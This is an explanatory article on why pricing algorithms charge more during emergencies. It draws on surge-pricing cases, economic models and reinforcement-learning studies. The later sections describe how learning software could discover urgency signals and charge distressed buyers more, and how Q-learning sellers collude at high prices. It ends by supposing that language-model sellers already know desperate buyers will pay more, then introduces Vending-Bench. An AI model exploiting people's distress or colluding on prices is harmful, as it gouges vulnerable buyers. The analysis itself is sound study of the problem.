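# How Pricing Algorithms Come to Charge More in Emergencies

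## What it means for an algorithm to raise prices in an emergency

On the night of 3 June 2017, as people tried to get away from a terrorist attack at London Bridge, Uber's software raised fares in the area by more than 200 per cent for 43 minutes, according to Harvard Business Review's *The Pitfalls of Pricing Algorithms*. Software now commonly sets or adjusts the prices of taxi rides, hotel rooms, airline seats and many products sold online. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms were already involved in pricing about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon.

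### Dynamic, surge and personalised pricing, and price gouging

Dynamic pricing means using software to change a price often as demand, supply or other conditions change. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by two American privacy and consumer groups, gives the example of a car park that reprices the same space every four hours. Prices can also fall. An online seller may cut its prices when stock is piling up, according to Brookings' *What is dynamic pricing, and why do consumers need better protections?* (2026).

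Surge pricing is dynamic pricing that raises fares when ride requests exceed the number of available drivers. The app multiplies the standard fare by a surge multiplier. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko (two of the three worked for Uber), reports that the multiplier peaked at 1.8 after a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in New York in March 2015. At that peak, a ride that normally cost $20 would have cost $36.

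Personalised pricing means setting a price from data about the individual buyer. Critics call it surveillance pricing. In *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, Novak (2026) treats personalised and surveillance pricing as the same practice, with businesses preferring the milder term. An investigation in Minnesota found that prices in Target's app jumped when a customer entered the store's premises, presumably because someone already at the shop is less likely to look elsewhere.

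Price gouging means charging an excessive price for necessities in an emergency, and many laws set a threshold for "excessive". A shopkeeper can do it without software, for example by tripling the price of face masks during a pandemic.

These terms overlap because dynamic, surge and personalised pricing are ways of setting a price, whereas gouging is a judgement about the price. A multiplier of 1.8 is only surge pricing after a pop concert, but it may also be gouging on the only road out of a wildfire. If the app added another dollar because the rider's phone was nearly flat, the fare would also be personalised. Whether Uber does this is disputed. Novak writes that the company can vary prices with a phone's remaining battery, while Uber says that surge depends on marketplace conditions and not on a rider's personal information. Legislators also mix up the terms. Geoghegan and colleagues complain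 that Maryland's 2026 law against personalised pricing calls the practice "dynamic pricing".

### Four kinds of pricing system

Every price that an algorithm sets in an emergency comes from a pricing policy, the rule that turns the system's inputs into a price. A person may have written the rule, or software may have fitted it to data. Some systems also have an objective, a quantity that the software is built to maximise.

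The simplest policy is a fixed formula. Suppose a ride-hailing company divides the number of requests in a district by the number of free drivers there and uses the result as the fare multiplier, with a minimum of 1. With 90 requests and 50 free drivers, the fare is 1.8 times the normal one. The company has a purpose in doing this, which in Uber's case is officially to bring riders and drivers back into balance, but the software only applies the formula and doesn't try to maximise anything.

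Real surge pricing is more elaborate than that, and Uber has not published its formula. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, worked out part of it by running 43 imitation copies of the Uber app across downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan and collecting four weeks of data. Uber had divided each city by hand into areas with separate multipliers, which changed every five minutes and closely tracked supply, demand and waiting times over the previous five minutes. When the researchers placed all 43 copies together in quiet neighbourhoods, the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour, so merely looking at the app did not seem to raise the price. Uber now says that it also uses forecasts of market conditions, and that staff cap surge in an area during major emergencies. Governments can press for a cap too. In October 2026 two Ukrainian ministries signed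 a memorandum with Uber and three other taxi services that limits fares in Kyiv during air-raid alerts to 75 per cent above the base rate, according to The Village Україна's *У Києві обмежать зростання цін на таксі під час тривог* (2026).

A second design feeds a forecast into an optimiser. Software uses past sales and current conditions to estimate how many people would buy at each possible price, then selects the price with the best predicted result. If a hotel's forecast is ten bookings at $100 or six at $150, the predicted revenue is $1,000 or $900, so the system charges $100. If tomorrow's forecast is nine bookings at $150, the system charges $150 without any change to its code. *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (2018) describes this approach of learning from past sales as the most popular one, and Airbnb's Smart Pricing, which adjusts nightly rates for hosts, broadly fits it.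 In this design, the code contains the objective, usually revenue or profit, which the firm chooses.

Other sellers base their prices on their rivals' prices. A shop on a large online marketplace may instruct its software to stay one dollar below the cheapest competitor. The seller chooses only the size of the gap. This rule uses no information about buyers, yet it can still raise prices in an emergency. If two rivals charge $20 and $35 for a torch, the shop charges $19. If the cheaper rival sells out during a storm, the shop's price rises to $34.

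Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The software sets a price, records what happened, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. It then shifts its policy towards prices that earned high rewards, and repeats. Bichler and colleagues distinguish this from the simpler "bandit" algorithm, which in its basic form compares prices only by the profit each one brought in. Reinforcement learning also takes account of the state of the market, such as past prices or the day of the week. People write the reward, but the software learns the pricing policy itself.

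From July 2018, the Chinese company Alibaba used software to price thousands of products on the shopping site Tmall, in field experiments that lasted months. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the inputs as each product's prices, its sales, the traffic to its page, and how it compared with similar products. The software set a daily price for each product, within a range that the engineers took from that product's past highest and lowest prices. The engineers also chose the reward. Raw revenue rose and fell with the number of visitors, so they switched to revenue per visitor. For fast-selling everyday goods that figure also varied too much, so they rewarded the change in revenue per visitor instead.

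Through trial and error, pricing software can find moves that an optimiser considering one day's profit at a time would have no reason to make. In the trial, for example, the software priced below cost and took a loss on day 26, in the middle of a clearance sale of handbags and clothes. Liu and colleagues credit that move with lifting profits for the rest of the sale.

### Three claims, and the evidence each needs

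People who complain about emergency pricing often make three claims together: that the price rose during an emergency, that it rose because buyers were desperate, and that an algorithm learned to do this on its own. Each claim needs different evidence, and showing that the price rose does not prove the other two.

Showing that a price rose during an emergency requires price records for the same trip or product from before and during the event. Matching records from a place the emergency did not reach help separate its effect from ordinary increases, such as those on Saturday nights. Research that traces prices around the time of an event is called an event study. Many event studies also subtract the price change in the unaffected place from the change in the affected one, a method economists call difference-in-differences. In some well-known cases, there is little doubt that prices rose.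 During the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, Uber fares reportedly reached four times their earlier level, and the company said its algorithm had responded to demand, according to CNNMoney (2014).

It is harder to show that the price rose *because* buyers were desperate. Part of a rise may be a scarcity effect, which comes from more buyers competing for limited supply, and part may be an urgency effect, which comes from each buyer being willing to pay more. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay before going without, and Geoghegan and colleagues note that it reflects desperation as well as means. Emergencies usually cause both effects at once. Шульга reports in *Уряд і сервіси таксі домовилися про обмеження цін у Києві* that taxi fares in Kyiv rise several-fold each time an air-raid alert stops the metro between the two banks of the river. More people then want a taxi, and each of them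 may want it more badly, so the fare alone is not enough to tell how much of the rise comes from each effect.

With a minute-by-minute record of requests and free drivers, an analyst could test whether crowding alone explains a higher fare during an emergency alert. The analyst would find an ordinary evening with the same ratio of requests to drivers and compare fares. If the fare was higher during the alert, crowding does not account for the difference. The simple division rule would never produce such a difference, because 90 requests and 50 drivers give 1.8 whether the crowd is leaving a concert or a bombing.

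Even so, urgency can raise the fare under that rule, although the formula doesn't measure urgency. After the Madison Square Garden concert, the number of people opening the Uber app rose to four times its usual level, but requests rose by much less. Hall and colleagues explain that many riders saw the surge fare and decided to wait or travel some other way. People running from danger are less free to do that. If fewer of them drop out, the number of requests stays high, and so does the multiplier. A comparison at equal ratios would miss this part of the effect, so the analyst also needs to know what share of riders went ahead after seeing the price.

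The claim that a system learned, without instruction, to charge desperate people more requires the most evidence. For it to be true, the pricing policy must have been learned, and nobody can have supplied the link between emergencies and higher prices. Establishing this would take the company's code, training data and objective. It would also take an experiment that a customer with only a phone could not run. The experimenter would give the trained policy two descriptions of the market that differ only in an urgency signal, meaning an input such as a burst of searches that tends to accompany urgent need, and check whether the price changes.

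The phrase "nobody told it to" can mislead, because it is also true of plain surge pricing. Uber's engineers wrote a rule that raises fares when ride requests outnumber available drivers, and an attack meets that condition. Presumably none of them wrote an instruction to charge more to people fleeing an attack, so the result may have been unintended, but it still followed from a rule that people wrote.

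The best-known public cases, including London, Sydney and Hurricane Sandy in 2012, all involve demand-responsive rules or forecasts. Chen and colleagues recount that Uber apologised and refunded rides after Sandy. These cases are good evidence that automated prices rise in emergencies, but weaker evidence of an urgency effect. They provide no evidence that software learned on its own to find frightened customers.

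### Whether reinforcement learning has exploited distress in practice

No public case appears to show a deployed reinforcement-learning system charging people more because they were in distress. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews systems that companies have deployed. Two of them affect the prices customers pay, and neither account mentions an emergency or a distressed buyer. One is Alibaba's. The other ran in five budget hotels in Shanghai from March to June 2015. It set a target average discount of 10, 20 or 30 per cent, based on the time left before the night of the stay and the revenue per room sold so far. About one time in ten, it tried a discount at random to keep learning. Its reward was the money from reservations, net of cancellations. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent, and the chain kept the system.

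Ride-hailing is where one would expect to see algorithms raise prices in emergencies. The ride-hailing system in Rawat's survey, which belongs to the Chinese company DiDi, helps match drivers with passengers but does not set fares. Academic research on pricing software that learns has mostly been about collusion, in which rival programs arrive at high prices without any agreement between their owners. Much of that work simulates one algorithm, Q-learning, and Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that real pricing systems use it widely.

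It is unclear how reassuring this is. Companies publish little about their pricing, and the Tmall and Shanghai trials measured what sellers earned, not who paid more or why. Alibaba's system also had some of what an algorithm would need to respond to urgency. Its inputs included page traffic, and its reward was based on revenue divided by the number of visitors. This removed the effect of crowd size and left the average amount each visitor spent, where an effect of urgency would appear. However, the engineers kept each product's price between its past low and high, so the software could not have charged an unprecedented price however badly people wanted the goods.

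## Why a revenue objective charges people in urgent need more

A higher price brings in more money from each sale but loses some sales. Whether total revenue rises depends on how many buyers drop out, and people in urgent need are less likely to drop out. This is the main reason software built to maximise revenue charges more in an emergency, whether a person wrote its pricing policy or the software learned it.

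### The markup rule

Price elasticity is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose a shop sells an item with an elasticity of 2 and raises the price by 1 per cent. It gains 1 per cent of the price on nearly every unit. It also loses 2 per cent of its sales, and on each lost sale it gives up the price minus the cost of supplying the unit. As long as the gain exceeds the loss, the shop should keep going. At the best price the two are equal, which gives the markup rule:

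(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

"Cost" here means the cost of supplying one more unit, so it excludes rent and other fixed costs. CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers*, a textbook chapter, derives the rule and applies it to an imaginary carmaker that spends $14,400 on each extra car and makes the most profit at a price of $27,200. The markup is 47 per cent of the price, so elasticity at that price must be a little over 2.

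Less elastic demand leads to a higher price because the seller loses fewer customers by raising it. If an item costs $15 to supply and elasticity is 4, the rule gives a price of $20. If elasticity is only 2, it gives $30 for the same item.

When elasticity is below 1, a seller who wants the most money will raise the price, because a 1 per cent rise loses less than 1 per cent of sales and so increases revenue. Elasticity usually increases with the price, since even desperate buyers have a limit, and eventually the seller stops raising the price. If an extra unit costs nothing to supply, this happens when elasticity reaches 1.

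### Sixty cars on four evenings

Suppose a ride-hailing company has 60 cars and an extra ride costs it nothing, so revenue and profit are the same. Everyone wants the same trip and sees the same fare. The example ignores any extra drivers that high fares might attract, so the fleet stays at 60. Riders' willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to a maximum, V. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) uses a similar even spread in its model of ride-hailing, though its range starts at the base fare.

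On a calm evening there are 100 riders and V is $40. At a fare of $20, half of them accept, so the company sells 50 rides and takes $1,000. At either $19 or $21 it would take $997.50. With an even spread and enough cars, the best fare is always half of V.

Now suppose a concert ends and 300 people want a ride, none of them any more urgently than before. V is still $40, so half of V is still $20, but 150 people would accept that fare and there are only 60 cars. The company can raise the fare without losing any rides until only 60 people, one in five, would still accept it. That happens at $32, which is four-fifths of V. Sixty rides at $32 bring in $1,920. Above $32, some cars stand idle and revenue falls.

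On a third evening there are 100 riders again, but something has frightened them and V is $120. The price, half of V, is now $60. Fifty riders accept, the company takes in $3,000, and ten cars sit idle.

Elasticity explains why the company earns more by raising its $20 fare when riders are frightened. On the calm evening, a 1 per cent rise from $20 cuts the number of willing riders from 50 to 49.5, a fall of 1 per cent. On the evening when riders are frightened, about 83 people would accept $20, and the same rise reduces that number by about a sixth of a rider, or 0.2 per cent. Elasticity at $20 has dropped from 1 to 0.2. The company maximises revenue by raising the fare to $60, where elasticity is back at 1.

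Suppose 300 frightened people want to leave, the company can provide only 60 rides, and the most each person would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $120. With enough rides for everyone, a price of $60 would bring in the most revenue, but 150 people would accept that price. The company can therefore raise the price to $96, at which only 60 people are still willing to ride, and take in $5,760.

| Evening | Riders | V | Fare that just fills 60 cars | Best fare | Rides | Revenue |
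|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | $40 | $16 | $20 | 50 | $1,000 |
| Scarcity alone | 300 | $40 | $32 | $32 | 60 | $1,920 |
| Urgency alone | 100 | $120 | $48 | $60 | 50 | $3,000 |
| Both | 300 | $120 | $96 | $96 | 60 | $5,760 |

All four fares follow from a result that Gallego and van Ryzin proved in 1994 in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons*. It applies to a firm with a fixed stock to sell by a deadline, such as the seats on a flight. If the firm can predict demand exactly, its best price is either the price that would maximise revenue with unlimited stock or the price at which the stock sells out exactly at the deadline, whichever is higher.

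On the concert evening, a ride itself costs nothing, so the markup rule holds only if cost includes the value of a scarce car. A 61st car would have brought in about $24 more. Counting that $24 as the cost of a ride makes the markup a quarter of the $32 price, as the rule requires when elasticity is 4.

Gallego and van Ryzin also found that a firm gains very little by constantly changing its price if it knows how demand depends on price and sales run only a little ahead or behind by chance. The best price then moves by about 10 per cent or less, whereas airline fares can differ by 100 per cent or more. They concluded that such large differences are mainly a response to shifts in demand itself. An emergency is a large, sudden shift in demand.

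### How much of the rise is scarcity and how much is urgency

When scarcity and urgency occur together, the fare rises from $20 to $96. There is no single way to divide that $76 increase between them, because each effect increases the dollar amount the other adds. If scarcity comes first, it adds $12 and urgency then adds $64. If urgency comes first, it adds $40 and scarcity then adds $36.

The crowd alone multiplies the fare by 1.6, fear alone multiplies it by 3, and together they multiply it by 4.8. The factor of 3 holds even if willingness to pay isn't evenly spread among riders, because tripling everyone's willingness to pay triples the best fare when an extra ride costs nothing. If each extra ride did cost something, the fare would rise by a smaller multiple.

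Airline pricing shows both effects. *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (Williams, 2022) uses data on individual flights to estimate a model in which fares respond to unexpected changes in demand and to changes in willingness to pay as departure approaches. Compared with a uniform fare, dynamic pricing helped leisure travellers who booked early and hurt business travellers who booked late. The late bookers were more likely to find a seat but paid more for it.

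Urgency can account for most of what people will pay to save time, so tripling V may not be an exaggeration. In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2024) studied Los Angeles motorway lanes whose toll changes with the traffic. Drivers pay to avoid a congested route, but 87 per cent of their willingness to pay did not grow with the time saved. The study attributes this part to the penalty for arriving late. The drivers' deadlines were presumably things like work and flights. None of them were escaping a fire, so the study supports the mechanism but provides little evidence of its size in an emergency.

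### What competition can remove

On the evening when riders are frightened, ten cars stand idle while people who would pay between $48 and $60 go without a ride. The company would have to cut the fare from $60 to $48 to fill those cars. It would gain $480 from the ten extra rides but lose $600 by charging $12 less for each of the 50 rides it was already selling, so it makes $120 more by leaving the cars empty.

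A seller can profit from doing this only if it has market power, meaning that it can raise its price without losing most of its buyers to rivals. In the textbook case of perfect competition, no seller is large enough to move the price, and the fare settles at the level that just fills the cars. That fare would be $16 on the calm evening and $48 on the evening when riders are frightened, so urgency raises the fare even under perfect competition. Market power adds $4 to the first fare and $12 to the second.

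When there is also a crowd, competition lowers the fare only if it brings more cars. With 60 cars, the fare is $96 under either a monopolist or perfect competition. This counts against the common view that only a monopolist could cause extreme emergency prices, although a monopolist may be the reason there were so few cars.

Market power can matter a great deal outside emergencies. In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) studied Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague where nearby drivers bid for each trip, the rider picks a bid, and the platform takes 10 per cent. They also simulated a platform that set fares and drivers' pay itself, without using data about individual riders. Profits nearly tripled and the share of requests that ended in a trip fell from 62.6 to 47.1 per cent, according to the team's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Does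 Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* The lost trips correspond to the ten idle cars. The simulation assumes that drivers stay on the platform after a large pay cut, so it probably overstates the gain in profit.

Competition restrains prices by raising the elasticity of demand that each seller faces. A rider who would pay $120 to get away still won't pay $60 if another app offers the same trip for $48. *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (2020), a theoretical model of robot taxis, finds that adding a second, identical company never raises the fare on any route.

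Emergencies tend to weaken this protection just when it is most useful. When a metro closes or the cheaper shop sells out of torches, the remaining sellers face less elastic demand even if nobody's need has changed. In practice, buyers usually lose alternatives at the same time as their need grows, and a seller can't separate the two effects using its sales figures.

### Repeat custom and reputation

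So far we have assumed that the company cares only about one evening's revenue. Most companies also want their customers to return, and this can change the best fare considerably.

On the evening when riders are frightened but there is no crowd, charging $60 instead of $48 earns the company an extra $120. That gain disappears if the higher fare also drives away six ordinary $20 rides later. Keeping the fare at $20 would fill all 60 cars but bring in only $1,200, which is $1,800 less than the $60 fare would. But if each of the 100 people who saw the $60 fare later took one fewer $20 ride, the company would lose $2,000, more than the higher fare had gained. This comparison is a little generous to the $20 fare, because 23 of the 83 people willing to pay it would find no car, and they might be annoyed too.

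Some evidence suggests that Uber's ordinary fares reflect this kind of calculation. In the 2020 draft of a paper based on Uber's data from Houston in the spring of 2017, when it had no ride-hailing competitor there, Castillo estimated riders' average short-run elasticity at about 0.18. By the markup rule, a company interested only in today's profit would have charged much more. Castillo found that fares were indeed well below the level that would maximise short-run profit, and suggested that Uber was giving up money now to keep its riders. The published version, *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025), estimates that, compared with a uniform price level of Uber's choosing, surge pricing lowers Uber's current profits by 0.5 per cent of gross revenue, while riders gain 3.57 per cent.

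These results make it hard to treat Uber's everyday surge pricing as simple short-run profit maximisation. They are weaker evidence about motive, because Castillo inferred Uber's interest in keeping customers from the fares and did not observe it. The draft's estimate of riders' longer-run elasticity, 0.633, is also below 1. It comes from week-long experiments in other cities, which were too short to capture riders who quit the app for good.

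Managers describe a similar restraint. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, interviewed five pricing executives and surveyed managers, and concluded that fear of a customer backlash discourages unfair uses of pricing software. This evidence is partly managers' accounts of their own good behaviour, but some managers do restrain their software. Spann and colleagues found that managers at a chain of gift shops in zoos and museums had set limits, including maximum prices and a cap on the price difference between similar products. Without these limits, the software might have priced one plush animal at $10 and another at $90.

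Such limits are necessary because a short-horizon objective omits repeat business and reputation. Suppose the software scores each fare by that evening's revenue, recording $3,000 for the $60 fare and $1,200 for the $20 fare. If a customer deletes the app a week later, the lost revenue falls on later evenings, and nothing in the data connects it to the fare that caused it. A rider who switches to a cheaper rival, by contrast, is missing from the same evening's sales, so the objective reflects competition even if no one specifies it.

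Academic models often make the same simplification. *Surge pricing* (Besbes, Castro and Lobel, 2020) studies a platform that maximises revenue, and notes that this can represent a ride-hailing company's short-term problem. In principle, a firm can optimise over a longer period, as Alibaba's clearance-sale trial showed. But the damage that emergency prices do to a firm's reputation is hard to measure, because it can take months to appear, it may spread to people who never saw the price, and emergencies are too rare to provide many examples.

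Even a seller who values future business has less reason to hold prices down in some emergencies. An evacuee who needs one night in a motel 200 miles from home will probably never return. Someone selling generators online under a name no buyer will remember has little reputation to lose.

### Need, wealth and who pays

When everyone sees the same fare, the best fare depends on what all the riders are willing to pay. Suppose that only ten of the 100 riders on the calm evening are desperate, with willingness to pay spread up to $120, while the other 90 are as before. The best single fare is about $21.40, hardly higher than usual. Raising it further would drive away too many of the 90, who can easily say no, so their presence protects the desperate riders from a higher fare.

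Personalised pricing removes that protection. If the software could pick out the ten, it would charge them $60 and everyone else $20, and revenue would rise from about $1,071 to $1,200. In the Prague simulation, tailoring fares to each rider's past choices raised the platform's profits by about 8 per cent over a single fare for each trip. About 62.5 per cent of riders were better off, but those least sensitive to both price and waiting lost roughly half the benefit they had been getting from their rides.

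Those riders were not necessarily the ones in the greatest need. A person may accept a high fare because the trip matters a great deal or because $60 is not much money to them. Buchholz and colleagues measure how much riders value time by dividing their dislike of waiting another minute by their dislike of paying another dollar. The top quarter of riders valued time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter, but a high value can reflect either hurry or wealth. In a draft paper, Castillo found that richer riders in Houston were less sensitive to price, though the estimate is imprecise.

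An algorithm that maximizes revenue responds to what riders will pay, whether they will pay it because they need the ride or because they have more money. During an emergency, one rider might have $45 left and need to reach a hospital, while another would pay $70 to be on time for dinner. At $60, the second gets a car and the first does not, even with ten cars idle. Taylor (2025), in *The Case for Algorithmic Pricing*, argues that dynamic pricing gives priority to those who need a product most, but adds the condition "if they can afford to do so". Whether that is a fair way to ration rides is a moral question, but the condition is essential because the price measures need only among people who have the money to pay.

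Poverty can also push a personalised price in either direction. A poor rider who can walk or wait is sensitive to price, so the software would offer a lower fare to win the sale. But if that rider has no car and cannot wait, they may pay almost all the money they have, and the software would have trouble distinguishing them from someone rich.

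## How a learning system finds urgent demand without being told to

Pricing software can learn to charge frightened people more without any concept of fear, just by tracking which prices earned the most under which conditions. If a condition tends to accompany urgent need, high prices will earn more when it is present, and the software will learn to charge them.

### The learning loop

A simple learning system repeats four steps. It observes some inputs, quotes a price, records the revenue from that quote, and updates its estimate of what the price earns. The update follows this formula:

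Q(x, p) ← Q(x, p) + a[r − Q(x, p)]

Here x stands for the inputs, such as the hour and the district, and p for the price. Q(x, p) is the current estimate of the average revenue from quoting p when the inputs are x. The revenue received, r, equals p if the buyer accepted and zero otherwise. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one result moves the estimate. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old estimate.

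Suppose the estimate for a $20 fare is $10 and a is 0.1. If the next rider accepts, r is 20 and the estimate rises to 10 + 0.1 × (20 − 10), or $11. If the rider declines, r is 0 and the estimate falls to $9. When half of all riders accept, the rises and falls balance, and the estimate stays close to the true average of $10.

Most of the time, the system quotes the price with the highest estimate. It must also try other prices occasionally, because an estimate changes only when the system quotes that price. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that competing sellers who use Q-learning can get stuck at a high price because none happened to undercut the others while trying out prices, so none learned that undercutting pays. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. By the same logic, a seller that never tried a high price on urgent buyers would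 never learn to charge it.

### What an urgency signal is worth

In this version of the ride-hailing example, the company has more cars than it needs, and its software chooses between two fares, $20 and $60. The most that calm riders will pay is spread evenly from zero to $40, and the most that urgent riders will pay is spread evenly from zero to $120. Half of the calm riders therefore accept $20 and none accept $60. Among urgent riders, five in six accept $20 and half accept $60.

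| Fare | Revenue per quote, calm rider | Revenue per quote, urgent rider | Average if one rider in ten is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10.00 | $16.67 | $10.67 |
| $60 | $0 | $30.00 | $3.00 |

If one rider in ten is urgent and no input helps to tell which, the software settles on $20 for everyone. The picture changes when an input carries some information. Let u be the chance that a rider is urgent, given what the system observes. The $60 fare earns more when

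30u > 10(1 − u) + 16.67u

This is true once u exceeds three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent. The software never calculates u, but its estimate for each fare moves towards that fare's average, so above 43 per cent the estimate for $60 ends up higher.

With one rider in ten urgent overall, a signal has to be at least 6.75 times as common among urgent riders as among calm ones to lift u past that threshold. Suppose 80 per cent of urgent riders, but only 10 per cent of calm riders, ask for a car during a burst of searches. Out of 1,000 quotes, 80 urgent riders and 90 calm ones ask during bursts. Urgent riders are 47 per cent of this group, so the software learns to quote $60 to all 170 people.

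This raises the company's revenue by only 1.6 per cent, from $10,667 to $10,833, which a manager looking at a revenue chart might not notice. About 72 people who would have taken a $20 ride go without one, 27 of them urgent, and another 40 urgent riders pay three times as much.

Real software can usually choose from many fares, so it can also use weaker signals. If the company could charge any amount, the best fare would climb gradually from $20 to $30 as u rose from zero to one half, then jump to $60. An input that raised the chance of urgency from 10 to 15 per cent would add about 80 cents to the fare.

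The code of such a system contains a count of recent searches, a list of fares and the update formula, but no reference to distress. The connection between a burst of searches and a $60 fare exists only in the learned estimates, although people chose the inputs and the reward.

The system can learn to charge more in emergencies without any data from one. Attacks and wildfires are rare, so they provide few trials, but people are late for flights every day. If those people search in bursts, as people in emergencies do, the software can learn a high fare from them and then quote it to people fleeing a fire. This is more likely if the software estimates revenue with a neural network instead of a table, because a network tends to give similar estimates for similar inputs.

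Recent sales can also signal urgent demand. Software with no other inputs might have a learning rate of 0.1 and try $60 on one quote in 20. If every rider suddenly became urgent, its estimate for $60 would start at $3 and, on average, overtake its estimate for $20 after about seven trials, or 140 quotes. A busy district could produce that many within minutes, but a small seller might need weeks, and the emergency would probably be over by then.

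### Which signals companies are known to use

For most of the plausible urgency signals, the evidence is incomplete.

| Possible signal | Documented | Alleged, denied or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of searches | Alibaba's Tmall trial used traffic to product pages as an input. | With Uber, 43 imitation phones opening the app together in quiet areas did not raise the multiplier. |
| Pickup place | Uber has set separate multipliers for different areas of a city. | Whether any company's software charges more outside a hospital or shelter is not public. |
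| Late booking | The Shanghai hotel system used the time left before the stay. Airline fares reflect travellers' higher willingness to pay close to departure. | Sellers do not hide this practice. |
| Closed transit | Taxi fares in Kyiv rise several-fold when the metro stops. | Extra requests could explain the rise even if the closure itself is not an input. |
| Phone battery | No documented use in pricing. | Novak writes that Uber can vary prices with battery level. Uber says surge does not depend on personal information. |

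Late booking is the clearest example of an urgency signal in everyday commercial use, but it is imprecise, since a person who books a flight for tomorrow may be going to a sales meeting or a funeral.

In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, told the American broadcaster NPR that riders with a low phone battery accept higher fares. He added that Uber did not use this to set prices. The claim that Uber charges these riders more remains an allegation, which the company denies.

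If battery level were one of hundreds of inputs to a pricing model, the model could learn from the correlation Chen described to charge people with low batteries more, without any employee deciding that it should. The company could then truthfully say that it had no policy of charging these people more. A statement that no pricing model receives the battery level, directly or through another score, would rule out much more.

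### Simulated sellers that observe demand shocks

The two-fare example has a single seller. When sellers compete, the outcome can be very different, even if the software correctly detects strong demand.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulated two sellers of an identical product, each using Q-learning. In every round, demand was either low or high with equal probability, and both sellers saw which it was before choosing one of 11 prices between 0 and 5. A monopolist would have charged 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. Ye ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and looked at the prices the sellers settled on.

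Full Q-learning replaces r in the update formula with r plus the highest estimated profit from the next round onwards, with that estimate multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 gives the simple formula again, while a factor close to 1 gives future profit almost as much weight as immediate profit.

At a discount factor of 0.96, the sellers charged the same price in both demand states in 49 per cent of sessions and charged more when demand was high in only 28 per cent. This suggests that a learning system that can see strong demand does not necessarily raise its price.

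Less patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.76, most often learned to charge less when demand was high, again in 49 per cent of sessions. Their prices averaged about 1.06 when demand was high and about 2.1 when it was low. In this market the cheaper seller takes every customer, so undercutting a rival gains the most when demand is high. The software learned to keep prices low at those times, which left little to gain from undercutting.

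Learned prices can still be harmful when they stay constant. The constant price averaged 2.66, far above the competitive level, which was close to zero. The sellers kept it constant partly because their memory held the previous round's prices but not whether demand had been high, so they could not distinguish a normal high-demand price from a deviation. A small design change reversed the most common result. When Ye added the previous demand state to the sellers' memory, prices rose with demand in 57.3 per cent of sessions.

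The sellers in Ye's simulation could also serve any number of customers. In an emergency, a seller with three generators left gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it will sell all three anyway. The pressure to undercut, which held prices down in the simulated booms, would therefore be much weaker.

Emergencies can also raise sellers' costs, and software may respond to that separately. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) simulated two sellers that each chose a profit margin over cost, while costs jumped occasionally by amounts taken from the inflation records of ten countries. Over 50 repetitions, the cost shocks made the market less competitive. The sellers kept higher profits even though they had not learned to reliably punish a rival for cutting its price. So a learned margin may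 widen during a disruption even when no buyer has become more desperate.

### How far the simulations carry over to markets

Simulated sellers often need unrealistically long training. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, point out that two Q-learning sellers took about 1.5 million rounds to reach high prices together in a well-known earlier experiment. That would take 14 years at one round every five minutes, the interval at which Uber's multipliers once changed, and about 4,100 years at one price a day, as on Tmall.

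A company can shorten the learning period by training its software in a simulation before using it. Luo and colleagues tested such software against an unfamiliar rival. High prices could still survive when the two sellers had equal costs. But Q-learning sellers were less able to keep prices high when they had fewer rounds together, and much less able when one had lower costs, as is usually the case with real competitors.

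These results are about sellers learning to deal with each other, which is hard because each one keeps changing its behaviour while the other learns. Learning which customers will pay more is easier, because riders do not change their behaviour after every quote. In the two-fare example, 140 quotes were enough. The slowness of collusion in simulations is therefore little reason to expect that a seller will be slow to find urgent demand.

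Learning is easier in simulations than in practice. Ye's simulated sellers saw the true state of demand in every round, whereas a real company sees only a rise in searches, which could be caused by a flood or a football match. The simulated buyers also never complain about the price, delete the app or go to a newspaper.

Real customers paid the prices in the Tmall and Shanghai field trials, but the trials did not single out urgent buyers. Alibaba's preferred reward for everyday goods, the *change* in revenue per visitor, could also have been misleading in an emergency. If sudden need raised revenue per visitor from $10 to $16.67 while the price stayed at $20, the software would have attributed the $6.67 increase to the $20 price and favoured keeping it, at least at first.

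### Language models told to make money

A seller based on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes its goal from written instructions. It does not have to discover by trial and error that a desperate buyer will pay more, because its training text includes many books and business articles that describe this.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, reported an example in February 2026. In its Vending-Bench test, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to the business magazine Inc., the models start with $500 and are free to set prices, choose stock and negotiate with suppliers. The main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models compete with machines at the same location.

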